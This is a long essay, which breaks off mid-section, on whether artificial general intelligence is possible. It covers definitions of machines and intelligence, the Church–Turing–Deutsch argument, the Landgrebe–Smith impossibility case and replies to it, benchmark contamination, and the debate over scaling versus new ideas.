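# Whether general AI can be achieved: new ideas, prior probabilities and proofs of impossibility

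## What it would take to settle whether general AI is possible

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the literature, is a machine that performs virtually any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Building one has been a central aim of artificial intelligence research since the field began, usually dated to 1956 at Dartmouth College. Some people who doubt that it will be built think that today's methods lack an essential idea, that more computing power will not supply it, and that nobody can say how likely its discovery is. Others try to prove that general AI is impossible.

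Someone could settle the question by building a general AI or by proving that nobody can. Otherwise, people have to reason with probabilities. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) put the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and gave an initial weight of 10% to the hypothesis that it is impossible. He describes such numbers as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and his estimate ranged from 1% to 18% when he used other inputs he found plausible. Such an estimate can guide a decision, but it is consistent with general AI being either possible or impossible.

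One working machine would be enough to establish that general AI is possible, even if nobody understood why it worked. This would be an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing or pointing to an instance. The instance need not be artificial, and many people consider the human brain to be one already. A proof of impossibility has to cover every machine in some class, including machines nobody has thought of yet, so it must be deduced from something that all of them have in common. Failed attempts can't prove impossibility, however many there are, because the next design may differ from all the earlier ones.

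In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved mathematically that no construction with straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof covers even constructions that nobody has tried, because the rules define exactly what counts as a construction. An impossibility proof for general AI would need equally exact definitions of a machine, which have existed since the 1930s, and of general intelligence.

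### What counts as a machine

The standard account is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current state, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Every program on an ordinary computer can be written as such a table. Turing showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other if its input includes a coded description of that machine. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, adds that the imitation generally runs much more slowly than the original. Anyone who counts speed as part of intelligence could therefore rate the imitation less intelligent.

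A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it, however long that takes. Some problems are not computable. Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Other problems are computable but intractable, meaning that the time or memory they need grows too fast with the size of the problem. For example, if the number of steps doubles with each added item, a problem with 300 items takes more steps than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time.

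A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof written in it. A machine that can check proofs can also, in principle, find them all by running through every string of symbols in order and printing the conclusion of each valid proof. Results about formal systems, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, therefore bear on arguments about machines.

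The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, connects these abstract devices to people. It holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a rule. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "calculating by following a rule" is an everyday notion with no formal definition. The main evidence for it is that the definitions of computability logicians proposed in the 1930s all cover the same problems. The thesis does not imply that thinking consists of following rules, or that no physical process could do more than a Turing machine. Someone can therefore accept it and still hold that general AI is impossible, provided they can name something that people do and that no calculation reproduces.

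### Four claims that share a word

Someone who says that general AI is impossible may mean that no machine could ever have general intelligence, that building one that did would cost more than anyone would pay, or that present methods will not produce one. Sometimes their only evidence is that nobody has done it yet. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim that no machine can have general intelligence covers every possible machine, so anyone who makes it has to support it with a deduction. Someone who claims that general AI is possible has to give an example or an argument, and the failure of impossibility proofs is not enough. The burden of proof is absent only for people who make neither claim and withhold judgement.

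If the standard covers only typed exchanges of limited length, the claim about every machine is false. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, notes that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task that runs through a keyboard. With 100 characters to choose from and inputs of 1,000 characters, the table would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. Nobody could build it, but it is finite, and a Turing machine can follow any finite table. Under such a standard, only an argument about the resources a machine would need could work.

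An argument that general AI would take too many resources needs numbers. The strongest evidence is a lower bound, a proof that every method in a class needs at least a stated amount of time, size or data. An estimate of what known methods would need is weaker and goes out of date quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a rate they consider conservative. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But falling prices do little against intractability. In the doubling example, a fourfold fall makes room for only two more items a year. A high price today therefore proves little. Someone who argues that general AI is out of reach has to show that the task becomes intractable as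 it grows, and someone who expects cheaper computing to solve the problem has to show that it doesn't.

The claim about present methods concerns a much smaller class of machines. Its defenders have to specify the methods and identify a defect that scaling (more computation, data and parameters with the same basic method) would not fix. Those who say that scaling will suffice also have to argue for their view, because a trend line does not show where it ends. Genewein and colleagues think the recent pace might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach might equally reach its limits by then. Even a conclusive case against present methods would not rule out general AI built with a method invented later.

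Anyone who says that general AI has already been built bears the burden of proof. They need to identify a machine and a standard that it meets, preferably one they set before seeing the results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes one such standard, proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which treats success on at least eight of ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. The lack of success so far is weak evidence about whether anyone will succeed in the future. In Davidson's framework, a probability below about 5% for general AI by 2036 makes sense mainly for someone who expected, before research began, that the job would take hundreds or thousands of years.

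### How the answer depends on the definition

No definition of general intelligence is as widely accepted as Turing's account of machines. Davidson defines general AI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human. A laboratory machine that could do everything people do, but at twice their wages, would not count, so this definition does not distinguish between general AI being impossible and its being unaffordable. It does allow several programs to qualify together. AGI Society is stricter in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It does not credit Astra with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, because a different, internal model produced the proof.

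*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without considering cost. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists drew from over a century of test results. Ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information, but this doesn't show that no machine could have that capacity. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the scores are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of current AI.

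The result also depends on how the ten scores are combined. If they are summed, strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs the whole, and applies the same principle to machines. A simple way to do this is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's score then drops from 57% to zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without calculating a total, arguing that the systems of 2025 fail because parity with an educated adult has to hold across the full profile. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

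A far stronger standard is universal competence, the ability to do every intellectual task. No machine can meet it, because deciding which programs will stop is an intellectual task that is provably beyond any machine. No person meets it either. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who concludes that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

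Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. According to Johnson, who wrote up their argument for the University of California, they hold that universal mastery cannot be a condition for machines when no individual human has it. That seems right, and it means that a proof that universal competence is impossible would not settle whether AI can reach human level. Their own standard is somewhat inconsistent, though. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that they begin by requiring a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismiss the demand for tasks that involve a body as anthropocentric.

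All these definitions concern what a machine can do, but some critics also care how it does it. Maudlin raised the look-up table for this reason, because its answers would be fine but it would have no intelligence at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same classifications as people by different criteria, and they gave confident verdicts when the evidence was thin and people held back. Misplaced confidence is poor performance, so it counts against the models on any definition. The difference in criteria matters only to someone who thinks that general AI must resemble human thought on the inside, and that person could not accept any test of behaviour,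 however hard, as an existence proof.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Some people now say the question is settled because general AI exists, and much of the dispute is over what would count. Chen and colleagues argued in February that current language models qualify by reasonable standards. In Johnson's account, they say the best models can converse well enough to pass the Turing test and perform at expert level, for example by winning olympiad gold medals, and they place revolutionary scientific breakthroughs in a superhuman tier that few people reach. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answered that this redefines a term that used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*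 (Bauschard, 2026) points out that OpenAI made no official declaration. AGI Society observed that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a full score would not prove AGI. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) reports a similar split among researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, an early proponent of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Researchers at Google DeepMind still place general AI in the future. Genewein and colleagues think it may come within the next decade or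 less, and Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the company's DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI".

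## Why general AI is widely thought possible in principle

People who disagree about whether general AI already exists mostly agree that it could. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) defends the more cautious claim that nobody currently knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI would fail to match human intelligence. When *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it was that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, the median answer was 90% and the most common was 100%. General AI as usually defined doesn't require subjective experience, so the same experts would probably be at least as confident that general AI is possible in principle.

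Much of this confidence comes from an argument about the human brain, which has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their intelligence depends entirely on physical processes, chiefly in the brain.
3. A computer could simulate those processes, given enough time and memory.
4. A simulation that responds to everything as a generally intelligent person would is itself generally intelligent.

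If all four are true, some possible program is generally intelligent.

### The brain as an existence proof

If human abilities are the standard for general intelligence, people have it by definition. Someone who agrees with Gopnik that nobody has general intelligence can replace the term with "the abilities people have", and the argument still works.

The brain therefore shows that a physical object weighing about 1.5 kilograms and running on roughly 20 watts can support general intelligence. Because the brain evolved, it also shows that such an object can arise without a designer who understands it. It doesn't show that a digital computer could do the same, so the argument also needs the premise about simulation.

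Physicalism is the view that the mind depends entirely on the physical or, more precisely, that no mental state can change without some physical change. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a report on AI consciousness, describes it as probably the dominant view today. Injury, disease and drugs all alter how people think, as a physicalist would expect. Dualists, who believe in a separate immaterial mind, have never satisfactorily explained how it would move the body. Physicalism is therefore well supported but unproven.

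The premise that a simulated intelligence is a real one holds if general AI means the ability to perform intellectual tasks, because a simulation that performs them has that ability. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a program that simulates someone adding two numbers does add them. Rapaport gives the example of a program that writes music in the style of Bach, which does write music, whether or not the music is any good. Someone who also requires understanding or consciousness can reject the premise, but they are using a different definition of general AI.

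### Whether a computer can simulate any physical system

The premise about simulation comes from *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, by the physicist David Deutsch (1985). The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following a rule, and Deutsch turned it into a claim about matter. His version, now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, holds that a single universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate any physical object on which people could experiment. "Finite means" requires that each step take at least some minimum time, involve only a finite part of the machine and follow a rule that someone could write down. A simulation is perfect if, apart from chance variation, no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original.

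A Turing machine can't meet this standard in classical physics. The position of a pendulum, for example, can be any real number within a range, and there are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so nobody could enter most starting positions exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with only finitely many fully distinguishable states. Quantum theory is therefore compatible with the principle. Deutsch wrote that the question of whether everything in nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He found some support in the theory of black holes, which implies that a bounded region has only finitely many distinguishable states.

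The principle thus combines a theorem about an idealised computer with a conjecture about nature. Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy, which physicists accept because their well-tested theories all satisfy it. He later expressed more confidence. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that general AI "must be possible", which is a little stronger than the 1985 paper supports. He was optimistic about the principle even though he thought the field had made no progress in six decades.

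General AI doesn't need a perfect simulation, or necessarily a quantum computer. According to Deutsch, a universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds that it can quickly simulate quantum processes that might take an ordinary computer impractically long. He thinks physicists might be able to deduce the principle from the laws of physics, and suggests that it require only a simulation of any desired accuracy. Even that is probably more than general AI requires. Drinking a cup of coffee changes the physical state of a person's brain, but the person remains generally intelligent. Random events in the brain are not a serious obstacle either. No Turing machine can reliably reproduce a truly random sequence, but a computer with a source of random numbers could produce the same kind of noise.

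The premise would be in doubt if the brain relied on a process that no Turing machine could even approximate. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that mathematical thought goes beyond computation. The Church–Turing thesis can't rule this out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* treats it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions. But *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) finds no empirical evidence that any physical process computes what a Turing machine can't. One proposed method for doing so would read the answers from the digits of a physical quantity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this would require preparing or measuring that quantity with unlimited precision. Such precision seems unlikely in a warm, noisy brain.

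*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) raises another objection, that if consciousness has real causal power over the physical world, computation alone can't reproduce everything a conscious person does, because computation is only an observer's description of a physical process. But if consciousness is itself physical, a good simulation would reproduce its effects on behaviour. To show that a machine couldn't match human performance, the paper would need to establish that consciousness affects behaviour in a way no calculation can imitate, and it presents even the causal power only as a possibility.

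Even if all the premises are true, the argument doesn't provide the program or set an upper bound on the time and memory needed to run it. The computer might need more memory than the universe could hold.

### What a neural network can represent

Some people argue that general AI is possible by citing a theorem about neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. A simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, passes each result through a fixed curve and takes a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights and constants are adjustable. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989 that networks of this form are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some such network stays within that margin of the function over the whole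 range.

The reason is easy to see with one input. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, subtracting one copy from a slightly shifted copy leaves a narrow bump. Enough bumps of the right heights, side by side, will trace any continuous curve. But if a hundred bumps are enough for one input, a grid with the same spacing needs 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, for ten inputs. Other constructions may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will be enough.

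It also doesn't show that training would find the network. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on a finite set of examples. It may stop at poor weights, and even a network that fits every example may be wrong everywhere else, because infinitely many continuous functions pass through the same finite set of points. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, so having this property doesn't show that a system will soon be intelligent.

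The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who deny that general AI is possible, also object to this use of the theorem. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they point out that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas living things deal with open and shifting ones. This seems less serious than the problem of training. What a person does next depends on their past, but a function can take that whole past as its input, and the past of one human life is limited. The function may be impossible to write down or learn in practice, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will find a suitable network, but one could still exist.

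### The argument that nobody can model the brain

Landgrebe and Smith make the fullest current case against general AI in their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it again in the essay of October 2026. They are materialists, so they accept that intelligence is physical, and they say their argument is not about the speed of computers. They reason that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. The brain, they argue, is a complex system that evolves, is never in equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states, and its parts depend on one another and on context. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the brain does. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared the best a machine could do with a weather forecast, which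 only partially emulates the weather.

The main formal claim in the case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. For example, one person's thousand rolls of a die will average about the same as a thousand people's single rolls. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of 10% over two rounds. This is about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.949.

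Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average, so it is a poor guide to a single player's prospects.

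Landgrebe and Smith connect this with how machines learn. Developers choose the model that makes the smallest average error on a sample of data, and treat that error as an estimate of how well the model will do later. The estimate is reliable if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that every kind of case is as likely as it was before. They argue that this condition always fails in the human world, so excellent results in training don't guarantee future performance.

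The gamble explains what non-ergodic means, but it doesn't help the case against machines. One sentence describes the process completely, and a computer can calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is regular but say that real complex systems are not, so their argument depends on that further claim. Non-ergodicity also doesn't by itself make the future differ from the training data. If a program were trained on a million players' records, a new player's record would come from the same distribution. The program could learn the rule and correctly advise that player not to play.

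When the data distribution changes, developers lose a mathematical assurance that the model will work. The model may still work if what it has learned also holds in the new conditions, as arithmetic does when prices change. An impossibility proof would have to show that every model must fail, including models that keep learning after training.

### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes a similar criticism of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that saying mathematics "cannot" model complex systems might mean that no known method can do it, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and cite the halting problem, Turing's result about which programs will stop, as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. But according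 to Rapaport, their evidence supports only the weaker claim. He finds no proof in the book comparable to Turing's. Instead, they appeal to the difficulty of the problem and to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about physics.

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith answer the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle by saying, correctly, that it is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if known, and they write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". Their objection is reasonable against a plan to copy a brain atom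 by atom, but they effectively concede the argument that some generally intelligent program exists.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would fail to predict an open environment, but the person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict it either. A simulation that did as well as that person at everything would have general intelligence by any standard that people can meet.

Rapaport also replies that a perfect model may be unnecessary. He distinguishes emulating a brain, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. Only the results matter for general AI, and they need only fall within the range of human ability. A self-driving car, for instance, would have to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it could still cause some. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who overlooks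 rockets and argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

He may be a little unfair about perfection. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, interprets their demand for an "adequate" model as a demand for predictions accurate enough to be reliable in the context where someone needs them. This requirement is more sensible, but it makes their argument harder to make, because they would have to show that no model could ever be accurate enough. A model would only need to match human accuracy, and human predictions are often poor.

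The comparison with weather also supports the case against general AI less than it seems to. A weather model can't predict where it will rain in two months, because small errors in the starting data grow, but it can produce realistic weather for as long as it runs. Similarly, a machine in conversation has to produce a good reply, but it doesn't have to predict the one a particular person would have given. Much of the evidence that complex systems can't be modelled concerns exact prediction, which most intellectual tasks don't require.

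### Whether people could learn under the same conditions

Like machine learners, people have only the past to learn from, through their own experience and through evolution, and they live in the same non-ergodic environment. An argument that data from the past can't prepare any learner for a changing world would therefore rule out human intelligence as well.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But an adult facing a new situation has had years of childhood and a very long evolutionary history as preparation. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith have to accept that some physical process turns this preparation into good responses to new situations, so they need a reason why no computer could run a process that does the same job. Pointing out that the brain is a complex system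 isn't enough, because a very different system might do the job too. Pointing out that nobody can write down equations for the brain isn't enough either, since evolution produced brains without any equations, and developers who train a network don't write down the rules it ends up following.

They do point to one difference. Much human skill is practical and unconscious, and they say no training data for it could ever exist. This may be an obstacle for a system that learns only from text. But a machine could, like a child, collect its own data by acting in the world and observing the results, and they would need to show why that could never be enough.

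Landgrebe and Smith made a more specific prediction in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that general AI requires the ability to hold a human conversation, and that no machine could master this in full generality. In their view, conversation varies too much for anyone to collect enough data, and too much of its meaning is implicit. They also argued that it lacks the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on more than the latest state. They said that nothing close to human dialogue had been achieved at the time, citing Siri and Alexa. Their standard was open-ended conversation in which the human doesn't have to make special efforts to accommodate the machine.

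Their book came out in August 2022, only months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. Chatbots now talk about almost any subject in ordinary language, and come close to that standard, at least in writing. They still make mistakes, and Landgrebe and Smith can say that "full generality" remains out of reach. But the obstacles they listed were supposed to affect ordinary conversation too. The lack of the Markov property turned out not to matter much, because a language model can take the preceding conversation as input when it generates the next word. There was also evidently enough data to get much further than they expected. This is a good reason to distrust the step from "we have only partial models" to "machines won't be able to do it", though it doesn't refute the general argument.

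### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from test scores. Their main complaint is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data and the model can then score well by remembering them. They discuss SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. The staff also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

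So the benchmark was a poor measure. Leaked solutions raise scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which the staff chose because a model kept failing them. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code to limit contamination, leading models scored about 23% when it was released, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. A score of 23% is also hard to explain by memory alone if the code was really private.

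When researchers hid wrong answer options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. These findings are a reason to discount high scores on old public tests. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the findings don't show general AI to be impossible, because a faulty test can't prove that the ability it is meant to measure doesn't exist.

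They do predict, though, that machines will fail when evaluators use new data kept out of training, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process.) Original proofs are a good test of this, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a problem that nobody had solved. The proof that OpenAI's internal model produced in its work on Navier–Stokes therefore counts directly against the prediction. Astra's score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence against it.

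Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and small artificial environments have fixed rules, and that they never denied that machines can handle such systems. This would leave them with a claim about open-ended situations, which is narrower than the claim about unseen sequences. Evaluators could test it by having machines work for months among people whose needs and circumstances keep changing. They could give human workers the same job for comparison, since people also do worse when conditions change.

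## The argument that general AI needs a new idea rather than more scale

Many researchers who expect machines to reach general intelligence one day doubt that present methods will be enough. They argue that general AI needs some ability that current systems lack, and that no amount of added computation and data will supply it under the present method. They conclude that general AI requires a conceptual innovation, meaning a new idea about how to build or train machines.

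If a model fails a test, that is good evidence that it lacks an ability, but weak evidence that the method used to build it can't produce that ability, because a larger model may pass. Even if the present method does fall short, it doesn't quite follow that general AI needs a new idea. Developers would need a different method, but it might be an old idea revived, or a long series of small adjustments that nobody would call a discovery.

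This view was common in early 2025. In a survey published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Most respondents worked at universities. The survey is evidence that informed people doubted scaling would be enough, but it doesn't identify the missing idea, and it predates the results of 2026.

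### What the critics think is missing

David Deutsch thinks the missing idea is philosophical. In his 2012 *Aeon* essay "Creative Blocks", he argued that only people can create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting theories from experience. On this view, a program that turns experiences and rewards into behaviour would be the wrong kind of program at any size. He thinks that until people understand this, they can't begin to say what a general AI would have to do.

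He still thought that "just a single idea" might be enough. He reasoned that since people can create explanations and apes can't, the necessary information must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. But that small difference could instead be evidence for scale, because human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and a few genetic changes might be enough to make an existing design grow for longer.

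Deutsch also rejects the usual tests. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Benchmark scores can't support or refute that claim, so his version of the argument is the hardest to check.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines lack knowledge of how the world works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes a remark he made before leaving Meta in 2025: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Large language models (LLMs) learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text. LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts the results of an action, so they can try out plans before acting. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding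 Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every word or pixel. It could therefore ignore the leaves on a tree while keeping track of a car. A robot running one version moved objects it had never seen.

A next-token predictor may develop a world model anyway. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, models that gave almost flawless driving directions for New York City had an internal map full of nonsensical routes. So prediction can produce a world model, but good predictions don't guarantee a good one. LeCun's argument depends on a much stronger claim, that prediction can't produce a good world model however large the predictor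 is.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks the missing ability is learning new tasks efficiently. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Under this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data.

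People learn to drive with far less driving practice than AI systems. The reporter for Transformer had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence in Florida, which comes to 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The system that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has also had years of practice at seeing and moving about.

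Gary Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with symbols, such as variables and rules that a program can store and manipulate exactly. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist whose company builds such "neurosymbolic" systems, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has small holes. He doubts that language models alone will ever invent anything truly new.

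These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating people, and his new company has raised over $1 billion to build them. If any of these projects produced general AI without the ingredients the other critics consider essential, it would prove those critics wrong.

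### The case for scale

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation, chiefly search and learning, work better in the long run than methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried for years to encode what experts know, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that built-in knowledge usually helps at first but later hinders progress.

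This history is a reason to be wary of Marcus's proposal, and perhaps of LeCun's. It isn't an argument against new ideas in general, because people had to invent the search and learning methods that succeeded. It doesn't particularly favour language models either. Silver, who studied under Sutton, objects to them partly because they learn from what people have already written.

Researchers made the case for scale more precise with scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computation to its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that a language model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

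In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by about 11%, over a range of many orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed formula in 2022, in a paper known for its model, Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Multiplying N by ten cuts the second term by a little more than half, and multiplying D by ten cuts the third by a little less than half. The 1.69 is constant and represents the unpredictability of the text itself.

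Such formulas let developers forecast the result of a very expensive training run from cheap ones. But they describe one family of methods over the range researchers measured, and they predict loss rather than ability. Nobody can tell from them how low the loss must be before a model can run a company or devise a new theory.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a current advocate of scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by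 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year until early 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

So pretraining hasn't reached its limit. But the figures don't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and Raschka says he would like to see them plotted against computation. The acceleration may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test data is small. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real.

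### A test for what counts as a new idea

The dispute is hard to settle unless someone specifies what would count as a new idea. Under one reasonable test, a method counts as new if the old method couldn't match it with any amount of computation and data that developers could realistically get, and if nobody could have arrived at it just by adjusting a quantity that the old method already had.

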